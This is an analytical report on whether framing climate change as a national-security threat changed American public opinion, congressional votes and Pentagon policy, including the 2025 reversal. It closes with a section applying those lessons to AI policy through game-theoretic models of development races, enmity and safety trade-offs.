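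Among the most conservative readers, the soldier's article on security raised the estimated share who thought humans cause climate change from 16% to 38%. The share who considered climate change very or extremely dangerous rose from 19% to 31%, though that result was less certain. Opinions on four policies, including limits on power-plant emissions and tougher fuel standards for cars, did not change.

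Motta and colleagues note that their articles recommended no particular policy, which might explain why policy views did not change. But the appeals in the 2018 experiment did recommend renewable energy, and military leaders hardly raised support for it either.

Many real soldiers hold such views. In a January 2019 survey by the same researchers, nearly two-thirds of US service members expected climate change to cause military conflict over food and water, and more than three-quarters expected it to damage American bases. Advocates should therefore be able to find a soldier to write such an article.

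Two other experiments found that military sources did not help. Payne, Gainous and Merry (2021), in *Do Source cues or frames matter*, compared the US military with the Environmental Protection Agency as sources, and threats to national security with threats to the economy. Among both Democrats and Republicans, messages from the military generally produced weaker belief in human-caused climate change than messages from the agency did.

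*How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* (Singh and Swanson, 2017) reports an experiment with 1,053 usable responses from Americans in March 2015. Participants read a paragraph on national security, human rights or the scientific evidence, or read nothing, and then rated the importance of climate policy from 0 to 10. Some of those who read about security also saw that the text came from the Department of Defense. On average, the security text had no detectable effect on the ratings, whether or not the source was named.

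Republicans who read any of the three texts with its source identified rated climate policy about 1.5 to 2 points lower than Republicans who read nothing. The drop was largest for the scientific text, from the National Academy of Sciences, so it was not specific to security or the Pentagon. The evidence for the drop is less convincing because it did not appear when Singh and Swanson asked people to rank climate policy against five other global issues.

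The kind of military source may explain part of the disagreement. Messages did better when they came from soldiers or military leaders than when they came from the military as an institution. Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon answered to Barack Obama in 2015, so Republicans may have taken its message as coming from a Democratic administration. In 2018 and 2019, a soldier who warned about climate change was contradicting a Republican president, and people often find speakers more credible when they say something unexpected for their side. But the four experiments also differed in wording and in what they measured, so these explanations are only plausible guesses.

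### Which security claim people hear

The security texts in the 2015 and 2018 experiments used the "threat multiplier" idea that warming brings shortages, migration and conflict. Other security arguments may work differently. In *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, Gainous and Merry (2022) compared arguments about global instability, localised threats and energy dependence.

The argument about energy dependence had the strongest effect, making Republicans more concerned about climate change but Democrats less so. It might help an advocate who can speak to Republicans alone, but a national campaign that used it might lose as many people as it won. Goodman's board included energy dependence among its four findings in 2007, but the board's phrase about instability became far better known.

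*Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Lockwood (2011) that measured support for particular policies. Compared with an argument about climate change, an argument about energy security increased support for renewable energy, but not for energy-efficiency rules or financial help to developing countries.

This makes sense, because wind and solar power can replace imported fuel, whereas helping another country cope with drought doesn't increase energy supplies at home. But domestic coal and oil can replace imports too, so a voter who cares mainly about energy security might support more drilling.

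The security framing may also appeal mainly to people who are already persuaded. *Speaking Through Security or Health* (2021), a student's experiment at Indiana University with more than 1,100 participants, compared security and health messages. Democrats who read about security saw greater risks and supported climate policy more than Democrats who read about health. That could help mobilise supporters, but it would not persuade the conservatives advocates chose the framing to reach.

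### When an opponent answers

Most of these experiments gave people only one side of the argument, but in public debate somebody usually replies. McCright and colleagues tested what happens when people also hear a reply, using 1,591 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk in February and March 2014, a sample more liberal than the country as a whole.

Each person read an invented news article. The control version briefly reported that scientists and policymakers wanted lower emissions. Four longer versions each added about 300 words on why cuts would help the economy, national security, public health or the care of God's creation. Half of the ten groups also read a 142-word summary of the usual arguments for denying climate change.

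The security article made people agree more strongly that emission cuts would help national security, by 1.00 point on a seven-point scale. When the denial text followed, it reduced that gain by about a third, to 0.66 points. The results were similar among people from military families.

But the article had just argued for the conclusion that this question asked about. The researchers also measured belief in climate change, awareness of its consequences, trust in climate science and support for emission cuts. The security article had no detectable effect on any of the four. Only the economic article raised support for emission cuts.

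The denial text lowered all four measures, mostly among conservatives. The researchers' estimates make it possible to work out the effect on support for emission cuts, which they measured on a scale from 1 to 7:

effect = −0.76 + 0.12 × political position

On a political scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 7 (extremely liberal), the 142-word denial text lowered support by 0.64 points among the most conservative readers and made almost no difference among the most liberal (+0.08). About 300 words on security did not change readers' views on emissions. McCright and colleagues suggest that the denial text had an effect partly because Americans already knew its arguments well.

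### How reliable the small experiments are

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much a short text can achieve. The researchers first tried to replicate the effects of three well-known strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that any of them persuaded. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, and six improved several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. The effects varied little between parties, and no message increased donations to environmental causes.

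The experiments on military messengers were too small to detect effects of that size. Suppose that half of one group supports a policy, and that a text really raises support to 54%. The number of people a researcher needs in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, is roughly:

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.04² = 2,450

Bolsen and colleagues had about 185 people in each group, and Singh and Swanson had about 150. With such small groups, only a very large difference is statistically significant, so the significant differences tend to be exaggerated. Motta and colleagues estimated a rise of 22 points, more than five times the largest effect in the 2026 study. Strong conservatives may respond that much to a soldier, since both the audience and the messenger are unusual, but researchers should repeat the experiment with many more conservatives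 before anyone builds a campaign on it.

Differences in how Republicans and Democrats respond need particular caution, because the two groups also differ in age, religion and other ways. If an article by a soldier persuades churchgoers especially well, and more Republicans go to church, a simple comparison will make party look like the cause. This problem is called omitted interaction bias. Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*, reanalysed ten studies that had reported on party differences and found that the differences often did not hold up once they accounted for this bias.

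The main argument for the security framing is that it reaches conservatives when other appeals fail, but the experiments support this only weakly. A trusted person in uniform may help, especially if he says something his audience does not expect, but nobody has shown that he wins lasting support for lower emissions. Researchers generally questioned participants within minutes of their reading the message, and Motta and colleagues note that people may forget such a message within days.

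### Legislators and officials

Goodman's board mainly needed to persuade Congress and the Pentagon, but these experiments tested ordinary citizens, some of whom were paid 30 or 50 cents for taking part. A legislator hears the same witnesses repeatedly and can question them. She also has to think about donors, party leaders and jobs in her district.

An admiral's testimony can influence how a legislator votes without changing what she believes, because it gives her a respectable reason to support a measure her voters might otherwise dislike. That may be part of why 46 House Republicans voted in 2017 to keep a climate provision in the defence bill.

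Military officials are a different audience because many have seen the damage. In March 2019 a flood covered part of the only runway at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, which houses the command responsible for American nuclear forces. An officer there needs little persuading that flooding is a military problem, but will not necessarily support a carbon tax.

Testing the framing on legislators would be difficult. Congress has only 535 voting members. Even if all of them took part and a random half heard from military witnesses, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more. They would also have to stop the members from talking to one another. The evidence on legislators therefore must come mainly from votes, laws and budgets, where the framing's effect is hard to separate from other influences.

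### What this suggests for AI

American opinion on AI differs from opinion on climate change. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These polls don't show why people held these views or how much they would give up to reduce the danger.

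Advocates used the security framing for climate change because many conservatives doubted that the problem was real. Most Republicans already think AI is moving too fast, so there is less to gain from using the framing on the public. It may still be useful with officials who share the public's worry but prioritize competition with China.

The likely counterargument also differs between climate and AI. The denial text in the 2014 experiment attacked climate science but not the security argument. Someone who opposes limits on AI can accept that national security comes first and argue that slowing down would let China win, as Donald Trump did in September 2026. If an advocate has taught an audience to judge AI by its effect on American power, that audience may find Trump's argument more persuasive.

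Researchers could test this by giving each participant one of four texts: one about loss of control, one about criminals and terrorists, one about China's progress, or a neutral one. Half the readers of each text would then also read that a slowdown would give China the lead, making eight groups. With 2,450 people per group, the experiment would need 19,600 participants, which is more than the 2026 climate study had but still possible to recruit.

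Researchers testing a security framing would have to ask readers separately about compulsory safety tests, slower development, an agreement with China and a faster American programme. A reader who has just learned about China's progress might well support both the tests and the faster programme. If the researchers asked only about the tests, they would miss the support for the faster programme, and the framing would appear to have helped safety.

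## What the security framing changed in climate policy, and what survived 2025

Survey experiments record what people say minutes after reading a text. Laws, budgets and votes take longer to accumulate, but they show whether nearly two decades of security arguments changed climate policy.

### Whether climate change was ever securitized

The security framing has failed the Copenhagen School's strict test, because no government has broken its ordinary rules to cut emissions, for example by closing coal plants under emergency powers. Hans Günter Brauch, a German political scientist, claimed in 2009 that governments were using security arguments to justify extraordinary and costly measures, such as a faster move to renewable energy. Oels (2013), in *Climate security as governmentality*, replied that people had demanded such measures but that there was no evidence of any government taking them.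 In the United States, Donald Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office in 2025, and his administration then used emergency powers to order ageing coal plants to stay open.

Oels thought other researchers had looked for change in the wrong place by examining climate policy. She examined the work of security professionals, who had begun to prepare for disasters, migration and conflict because they did not expect governments to stop the warming. Their measures, which Oels considered routine, were meant to help societies cope with disruption, not to reduce emissions.

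By the looser tests, the security framing did change climate policy, at least in the United States. Rita Floyd counts it as exceptional when existing security agencies take on a subject they had never handled, and several did. The Navy set up a climate task force in 2009, and the CIA opened a centre on climate change the same year, though it closed the centre as a separate office in 2012. In his doctoral thesis, Franziskus von Lucke reports being told in an interview that the armed forces could spend money on climate work only if they classed climate change as a threat to national security (von Lucke, 2018, *Overheated Security?*). If the interviewee was right, the label legitimised spending that would not otherwise have been legitimate, which meets the test that von Lucke and his colleagues proposed in 2013. The restriction would also have given officials a financial reason to use the label,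 whatever they thought about the climate.

Von Lucke calls the American securitization highly successful because it changed what climate change meant in political debate. He agrees, however, that it stayed below the strict threshold, and he found little sign of the panic politics that the Copenhagen School had feared. These findings don't depend on whether emissions fell, so an advocate who wanted lower emissions has to look at what the security framing led governments to do.

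### The United States, Germany, Mexico and Turkey

The best comparison of results is a 2016 book by Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann on climate-security debates in four countries. According to *The Securitisation of Climate Change* (2016), IBEI's notice for a seminar on the book, they chose two industrialised countries and two emerging economies, each pair with one leader and one laggard in climate policy. They classified the claims in these debates by the six types in their earlier scheme.

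| Country | Prevailing claim | How far it went | Policies it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (laggard) | Territorial security | Far, especially from 2007 | Defence planning, intelligence and some foreign aid |
| Germany (leader) | Individual security, with risk as a less alarming alternative | Far | Emission targets, taxes, energy and development aid |
| Mexico (leader) | Individual and planetary risk | Less far than in Germany or the United States | Climate law, disaster planning and insurance |
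| Turkey (laggard) | None that gained wide acceptance | Largely unsuccessful | No notable effect |

Speakers in Germany mostly emphasized the danger to poor people in hot countries. Von Lucke thinks this helped governments justify an ecological tax reform, the move away from fossil fuels, and some of the most ambitious emission targets in the world. This framing had little effect on the German armed forces. Speakers in Mexico were more concerned with their own population, and Mexico added climate change to its civil protection system and national atlas of risks. But von Lucke thinks security arguments played only a supporting role there, because Mexican politicians also presented climate policy as an economic opportunity and a matter of global justice.

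The same national differences may explain both the claims and the policies, so we can't conclude from the comparison that American advocates chose the wrong kind of claim. German politicians avoid military arguments because of their country's history, while Americans trust their armed forces more than almost any other institution. A country where voters respond to the suffering of distant farmers may well cut emissions for other reasons too.

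American experience also gives some reason to doubt that a different claim would have worked. In the early 2000s, members of Congress described climate change as a danger to health and a long-term risk, and von Lucke finds that these arguments failed to win over conservatives. They may have worked better in California. Its senators stressed the dangers to the state, and it passed a major emissions law in 2006, but its Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, also wanted one.

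### What Congress voted for

The national-security argument brought more climate bills before Congress. Members introduced 106 in 2005 and 2006, and 235 in the next two years. Democrats had won control of both chambers in between, which probably explains part of the rise. The main bills explicitly mentioned security. The Lieberman-Warner Climate Security Act and the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009 would both have capped emissions and let companies trade permits.

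None of these bills became law. The 2009 bill passed the House by 219 to 212, with only eight Republican votes, and never came to a vote in the Senate. Von Lucke blames the financial crisis, fear of harm to industries in members' home states, and the rise of the Tea Party movement. He also thinks the security argument did not suit the bills. One of his interviewees said that "standing beside a soldier does not make an environmental bill security relevant". Someone told that storms threaten naval bases will want to protect the bases, and may suspect a trick when the speaker proposes a market in carbon permits.

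Military provisions did better. On 13 July 2017 the House voted 234 to 185 to reject an amendment by Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, that would have removed the defence bill's call for a report on climate threats to bases. Axios' *Dozens of Republicans side with Dems on climate vote* notes that Perry also wanted to remove the phrase "direct threat". *House Votes Down Amendments to Decouple Military from Climate Policy*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that opposes climate regulation, counts 188 Democrats and 46 Republicans against the amendment and no Democrats for it.

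About a fifth of the Republicans who voted supported the climate provision, and the amendment would have passed if 25 of them had switched sides. Fewer than one in twenty Republicans had supported the 2009 bill. The two votes are only roughly comparable, because a report on flooded runways costs almost nothing, whereas a cap on emissions affects every power company. That difference in cost may explain the votes better than the security argument does.

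Sherri Goodman expected members of Congress to protect the bases in their districts, but the roll call in the Congressional Record only partly matches that expectation. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican and former Air Force general who had commanded the wing at Offutt, voted to keep the provision. But Neal Dunn, whose Florida district included Tyndall Air Force Base, and Walter Jones, whose North Carolina district included the Marine base Camp Lejeune, voted to remove it. Hurricanes badly damaged both bases the following year.

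### What the Pentagon gained

Congress created several legal duties to plan for climate change and report on it. The defence act for 2008 required the Pentagon to consider climate change in its next strategy documents, and the act for 2018 ordered the report that Perry had tried to stop. The Pentagon delivered that report in January 2019. It covered 79 bases and found about two-thirds of them exposed to recurrent flooding. Congress had also asked for a list of each service's ten most vulnerable bases, which the report left out.

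The defence act for 2019 probably mattered more. It gave "military installation resilience" a permanent legal definition, which covers a base's ability to withstand extreme weather and changes in environmental conditions but does not mention climate change. Trump signed the act in August 2018, when Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress.

Funding followed, but not enough to change the Pentagon as a whole. By 2010 the armed forces had spent $2.7 billion on energy efficiency, according to von Lucke. Floodlight's *Pentagon retreats from climate fight even as heat and storms slam troops* reports that the Biden administration sought $5 billion for military climate work in the 2024 budget. That was about 0.6% of the Pentagon's request that year, and it included reducing fuel use in battle and strengthening bases, which have military value regardless of the climate.

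Some of von Lucke's interviewees also told him that the Pentagon enforced its long-standing environmental regulations more strictly once climate change counted as a security threat. Others thought the security label protected moderate Republicans from ridicule when they discussed climate change. The interviewees had worked on climate security, so their recollections may overstate its influence.

### Which of the alleged costs are real

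Critics of the security framing expected it to favour adaptation over emission cuts, portray migrants as a threat, and enlarge the role of the armed forces. The evidence is better for some of these effects than for others.

Adaptation came first in American policy. The Pentagon wrote adaptation plans in 2012 and 2014 and its regional commands assessed their own risks, while Congress passed no law to limit carbon emissions. According to von Lucke, the security framing contributed to this outcome. Many conservatives came to accept that the climate was changing but not that people were causing it, so they could support strengthening military bases, which would be useful in any case, and still oppose limits on emissions. Defence think tanks also gained influence, while environmental groups and scientists lost it.

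It is harder to show that the framing prevented any emission cuts in the United States. Most of those conservatives had opposed limits before anyone mentioned security, so advocates may have made a small gain without giving up a larger one. In Germany, security arguments about vulnerable people accompanied emission cuts, which also suggests that such arguments need not displace cuts. In December 2024, before Trump returned to office, Congress moved to block a Biden administration plan to make defence contractors track their greenhouse gases (Conger, 2025, *Climate Security Provisions in the 2025 National Defense Authorization Act*). This was the clearest sign of a limit to the Pentagon's usefulness for climate policy, because many people who supported military resilience would not accept tracking contractors' emissions.

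The evidence that the security framing presented migrants as a threat comes mostly from documents. In the Pentagon's 2003 scenario of abrupt climate change, the United States strengthens its borders against starving people from the Caribbean, Mexico and South America. American aid strategy in 2012 described water shortages and displacement as possible dangers to national security. But the studies of American policy by Oels and von Lucke do not identify a border law or a deportation that officials justified by climate change. Trump justifies his restrictions on migration with claims about crime, jobs and sovereignty, and he is unlikely to cite climate change because he denies that it is a danger.

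The armed forces have taken on more disaster work. Floodlight cites the Center for Climate and Security's count of more than 230 American military deployments to climate emergencies since 2022, and a Pentagon figure of nearly 4 million days of National Guard service over a decade. That averages about 1,100 people a day, out of a Guard of roughly 430,000. But storms and fires create this work whether or not officials call climate change a threat. More than 50,000 Guard troops responded to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, two years before Goodman's board published its report.

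The framing probably had more influence on foreign aid. Von Lucke describes closer cooperation between the Pentagon's Africa Command and the American aid agency, USAID. The agency adopted Goodman's phrase "threat multiplier" and cited military strategies to justify its own climate work, though he could not tell whether these changes brought it any extra money.

### The reversal in 2025

Von Lucke suggested in 2018 that the security label could protect climate policies from a sceptical president such as Trump, whose second term tested that suggestion.

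On 7 March 2025 the Pentagon said it was scrapping its entire portfolio of social science research. It cancelled 91 studies and expected to save $30 million in a year, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). The Department of Defense's *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025) presents the cuts as a way to move money to weapons technology. Climate was one of several subjects affected. The department's list of terminated grants includes Princeton's $1.27 million study of climate change and competition between great powers, and a George Mason University study of AI infrastructure in different countries.

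Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his own reasons two days later, writing that the department "does not do climate change crap". In a 17 March memo (Department of Defense, 2025), he ordered the department's branches to remove climate change from their mission statements and stop budgeting for climate initiatives. Over the following months, the climate plans of the Army, Navy and Air Force disappeared from public websites, and the Pentagon shut down the portal where planners had obtained climate data.

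The cancelled research was cheap for the Pentagon, which spends $30 million in about 20 minutes, but it was the research most relevant to the original claim that climate change multiplies threats. One $2 million project would have studied whether rising seas and extreme weather could cause instability in the Philippines, Guam and Japan, where the United States would need bases in a war with China. The Pentagon adopted the phrase "threat multiplier" in its 2014 defence review, and in 2025 it stopped funding studies that might have shown how much climate change multiplies threats.

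The intelligence agencies dropped the subject at about the same time. Their 2025 annual threat assessment was the first in over a decade not to mention climate change, and the 2026 assessment did not mention it either (Sikorsky, 2026, *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*). The 2026 text describes the Arctic as more accessible without explaining that the ice is melting. It comes closest to the subject in a sentence about extreme weather driving migration, particularly from Central America, but leaves out the warming that makes such weather worse. The Pentagon's January 2026 National Defense Strategy also left out climate change.

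Trump's first term had been much milder. His strategy documents also omitted climate change, but the intelligence agencies kept it in their threat assessments. In 2019 the White House tried and failed to put William Happer, a physicist who rejects mainstream climate science, in a position to censor such analysis. Trump's first defence secretary, James Mattis, had told senators in writing that climate change affected stability in places where American troops operated.

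Intelligence assessments continued to cover climate change through Trump's first term because senior officials let analysts include it. By 2025 new officials were in charge who objected to the subject, and analysts lost that protection. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, gutted the office that had analysed climate and the environment and accused it of pursuing a political agenda.

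Something similar happened under George W. Bush. His administration renamed the Pentagon's environmental security office, and his national security strategies of 2002 and 2006 drew no direct link between the environment and security. But an environmental research programme that Congress had created by law in 1990 outlived his presidency. Goodman knew this history, so her confidence in 2024 that directives would last is a little surprising.

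### What Congress and the armed forces kept

Hegseth's March memo contained a large exception. The Miami Herald reports that it allowed the Pentagon to keep assessing "weather-related impacts on operations" and improving the resilience of its bases. Within days, the Pentagon updated its guidance on the master plans legally required for every major base.

The rebuilding of Tyndall that began in Trump's first term has continued. Hurricane Michael damaged more than 600 buildings there in 2018, and the bill came to nearly $5 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Drops ‘Climate Change’ Language While Fortifying Bases* (2026), the new buildings stand more than a foot above the ground to stay dry through 75 years of sea-level rise. Their roofs can withstand winds of 165 miles per hour, and artificial oyster reefs will weaken the waves offshore.

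The defence act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, shows the same division. It passed 312 to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate. The House Armed Services Committee's *Restoring Lethality and the Warrior Ethos* says the act cuts over $1 billion from climate programmes and authorizes none. The Washington Times (2025) puts the cut at $1.6 billion, the amount in the Pentagon's budget request. Floodlight could not establish where most of that money would come from and identified only one item, a $6 million grant to reduce emissions from Navy ships.

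The same act nevertheless strengthens several protections against the weather. Tilghman (2026), in *FY2026 NDAA*, a report by Congress's research service, lists the relevant provisions:

- The legal definition of base resilience now also covers disruptions to energy and water, and environmental hazards that people cause.
- The Pentagon must develop a plan for water security at each base, based on the risks there.
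- The Army, Navy and Air Force must write 20-year plans for improving their infrastructure.
- The limit on what the defence secretary may spend under one authority for replacing damaged buildings rises from $100 million to $300 million.

The higher limit would cover only about 6% of the cost of rebuilding Tyndall, so the Pentagon would still have to ask Congress for money after a major hurricane. Congress also added support for training the National Guard to prevent and fight wildfires, according to a summary of the act by NGAUS (2025), the Guard's professional association.

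John Conger, a former Pentagon official who later ran the Center for Climate and Security, thinks the act reflects what the armed forces now face. In *Preparing for Disaster*, Conger (2025) writes that earlier acts dealt with long-term resilience, the Arctic and climate risk assessments, while this one is narrower and more practical. That reading is generous, because although preparing for the next fire is useful, Congress has given up some of the long-term work that would help the Guard estimate how many fires to expect in 2045.

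Legislators have since kept to the new vocabulary. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act includes a fire-detection programme and a trial of firefighting drones. A July 2026 bill would require the Pentagon to collect data on what "extreme weather and incremental change" cost its bases (Policy Soup, *H.R. 9888*, 2026). "Incremental change" presumably includes rising seas.

### Britain, Germany, Australia and NATO

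The retreat was mainly American. Germany published an intelligence assessment of climate risk in 2024, and Britain released one on nature, biodiversity and security in early 2026. Australia has made a similar assessment but kept it secret, so voters and most legislators there cannot cite it. Sikorsky, who directs the Center for Climate and Security, wants more countries to produce their own assessments because many had relied on American analysis.

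NATO's position is less clear. Its main strategy document, from 2022, calls climate change a defining challenge and a threat multiplier. But the very short declaration from its June 2025 summit focused on military spending and did not mention climate change. European governments wanted to keep Trump committed to the alliance and had little reason to start an argument about the climate.

Evidence from other countries also suggests that climate policy can survive a change of government. Von Lucke credits security arguments with helping to keep Germany's emission targets in place after a less environmentally minded coalition took office in 2009. In Mexico, he found that the president elected in 2012 cared less about the climate than his predecessor but had not broadly abandoned the country's commitments by 2018. Both cases were easier tests of whether climate policy could survive than the United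 States, because neither government was as hostile to it as Trump's.

### Why some gains lasted

| Gain in the United States | What it depended on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change in threat assessments and strategies | The officials who approve them | It disappeared |
| Research on instability abroad | Pentagon grants | The Pentagon cancelled it |
| Climate plans and the data portal | Pentagon policy | The plans went offline and the portal closed |
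| Tracking of contractors' emissions | A proposed regulation | Congress moved to block it before Trump returned |
| Legal definition of base resilience | A statute | Congress widened it |
| Storm-resistant rebuilding at Tyndall | Money from Congress and building contracts | It continued |

The simplest explanation, that laws last longer than policies, is true but incomplete. A defence secretary can cancel a directive quickly but has to ask Congress to change a statute. Congress can change its mind too, however. In July 2025 it cut back many of the clean-energy tax credits it had created in 2022. The 2026 defence act repealed a 2004 law that had required building standards to protect bases against terrorists, so even a statute about an undisputed security threat is not safe.

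The surviving measures also make sense to someone who does not believe that people are warming the planet. A commander who thinks the climate has always changed still wants to keep the runway from flooding. All the losses in the table are harder to justify to such skeptics. Someone who considers climate change a distraction will see little reason to study how drought might weaken a foreign government, and no reason to track emissions.

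Local interests also fit this pattern. Work at Tyndall employs builders in Florida, and wildfire training pays Guard members in nearly every western state, but few American voters have a stake in a study of Philippine coastlines. The surviving gains each had a legal basis, an ordinary military purpose and local beneficiaries, so a handful of cases cannot show which mattered most.

Von Lucke's forecast that the security label would shield climate policy was mostly wrong for the Pentagon. The label did not protect the programmes that used it openly, and it may have made them easier to find and cut, since Hegseth's staff could search documents for the word "climate". The measures that lasted were those their supporters could describe as protection against weather. USAID's climate work had used the military's language for years, and it ended when the administration closed the agency in 2025.

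Advocates also cannot claim full credit for what survived. The Air Force would have repaired Tyndall after a hurricane even if nobody had called climate change a threat multiplier. The framing may have affected how it rebuilt, for example by persuading planners to raise the floors for water levels that will not arrive for decades. That would be a real gain, but a much smaller one than the whole $5 billion base.

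It also depends on information the Pentagon no longer collects or shares. The engineers at Tyndall needed a 75-year sea-level projection to decide how high to build. Engineers planning the next base can still get projections from universities and other governments, but they no longer have the Pentagon's own portal. An officer who requests money to prepare for 2100 has to justify it without mentioning climate change.

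## Does national-security framing of AI cause a race?

Emitting more carbon dioxide doesn't give a country a weapon. Officials who see climate change as a threat to their own country may spend too much on sea walls and too little on clean power, but they have no reason to burn extra coal. More capable AI, however, may bring better drones, cyberattacks and intelligence. An official who sees a rival's AI as a threat may therefore recommend developing AI faster, while people who fear losing control of AI want to slow its development.

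Coal and oil also power armies and factories, so the contrast with AI is only partial. But a country with a good enough substitute could keep that power without the emissions. AI's usefulness is much harder to separate from its danger, because the skills that make a system valuable as a weapon, such as hacking and planning, also make it harder to control.

Framing climate change as a national-security issue mostly wastes effort if it fails, but framing AI that way adds to the danger if it makes developers and governments less careful.

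### How enmity reduces caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how competition can make people less careful. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. The model uses these quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
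- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much a team minds losing to another.

The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

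In the model, enmity therefore equals the largest risk of disaster a team would accept to be sure of winning, if the alternative were a rival's perfectly safe AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) endorses the concern of Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control, which would imply enmity of at least 0.1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues show that each team then chooses

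s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if the result is 1 or more.

Suppose two teams have a μ of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, and both start with safety of 0.9. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52%. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.9 to it, so it gains about 0.018. It also loses 0.005, because the risk of disaster rises by one percentage point in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger, so it makes the cut, and its rival does the same. Both keep cutting until safety reaches 0.25, where the gain from a further cut (0.02 × 0.25) equals the loss. The chance of disaster is then 75%, and each team expects a payoff of 0.125, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety.

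With enmity of 0.1, neither team would move away from complete safety. A team that cut safety by 0.01 would gain only 0.002 (0.02 × 0.1) and still lose 0.005.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more about their own or each other's capability. For two teams and μ at 0.5, these give the following chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
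|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 70% | 19% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, but by much less when each team knows only its own capability. Information about rivals makes the race more dangerous because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has more reason to skimp on safety.

A national-security framing could raise enmity by making a rival's victory seem worse. On any scale of values,

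enmity = (own success − rival's success) ÷ (own success − disaster)

Suppose an American official values an American success at 100, a Chinese success at 0 and a disaster at −100. Her enmity is the gap between the first two values divided by the gap between the first and the third, which is 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5. A briefing that convinces her China would use AI to dominate the world might lower the value she puts on a Chinese success to −100, which would raise her enmity to 1. If a briefing on loss of control instead convinces her that a disaster would mean human extinction, she might value a disaster at −900, which would lower her enmity to 0.1. Two briefings that both present AI as a grave threat can therefore have opposite effects on her enmity.

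The model also partly supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives time for safety. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, so a bigger lead makes it more careful. But if a government doubles its lead through a campaign that also doubles enmity, the leader is no more careful than before.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between countries, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by the winner to share very large profits, which would leave the losers better off.

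The percentages in the table aren't forecasts, since they depend on an invented value for μ. The model also assumes that teams choose their level of safety only once, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that nobody can pause, inspect a rival or make a deal. Most importantly, it takes enmity as given, so it shows what happens if enmity rises, but not whether a speech or a briefing would raise it.

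### Pauses, secrecy and safety work

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop the assumption that nobody can pause. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. There is no risk as long as neither firm's AI goes beyond what safety research can handle. Past that point, a disaster could happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's.

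If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research without any government telling them to, because neither wants to lose its future profits. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Talk of a race could matter most here, because two firms that would have paced each other may race simply because they keep hearing that the other side will never slow down.

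Suppose full-speed progress by both firms raises their profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half that speed. The formulas imply that both firms earn more by pacing if running ahead carries a constant disaster risk above 5% a year. At 4% they earn more by racing, even though a disaster would be more likely than not within 18 years. The model assumes that firms care only about their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

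Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information is dangerous because teams choose only once and can use it only to decide how many corners to cut. When firms can respond to each other, information also lets one of them slow down without fearing that the other is secretly far ahead. This is a problem for the national-security framing because security institutions keep secrets by habit, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will increase secrecy.

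In some models, safety research can raise the risk of disaster. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works, including a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety encourages developers to release less mature systems. To illustrate with invented numbers, a company might normally test a system for two years and release it with a 5% risk of disaster. If a new technique halves the risk at every stage, the company may release the system after six months, when the risk is 8% instead of 16%. The public then faces an 8% risk rather than the original 5%. Stafford and colleagues also found that competition is especially dangerous when developers are closely matched.

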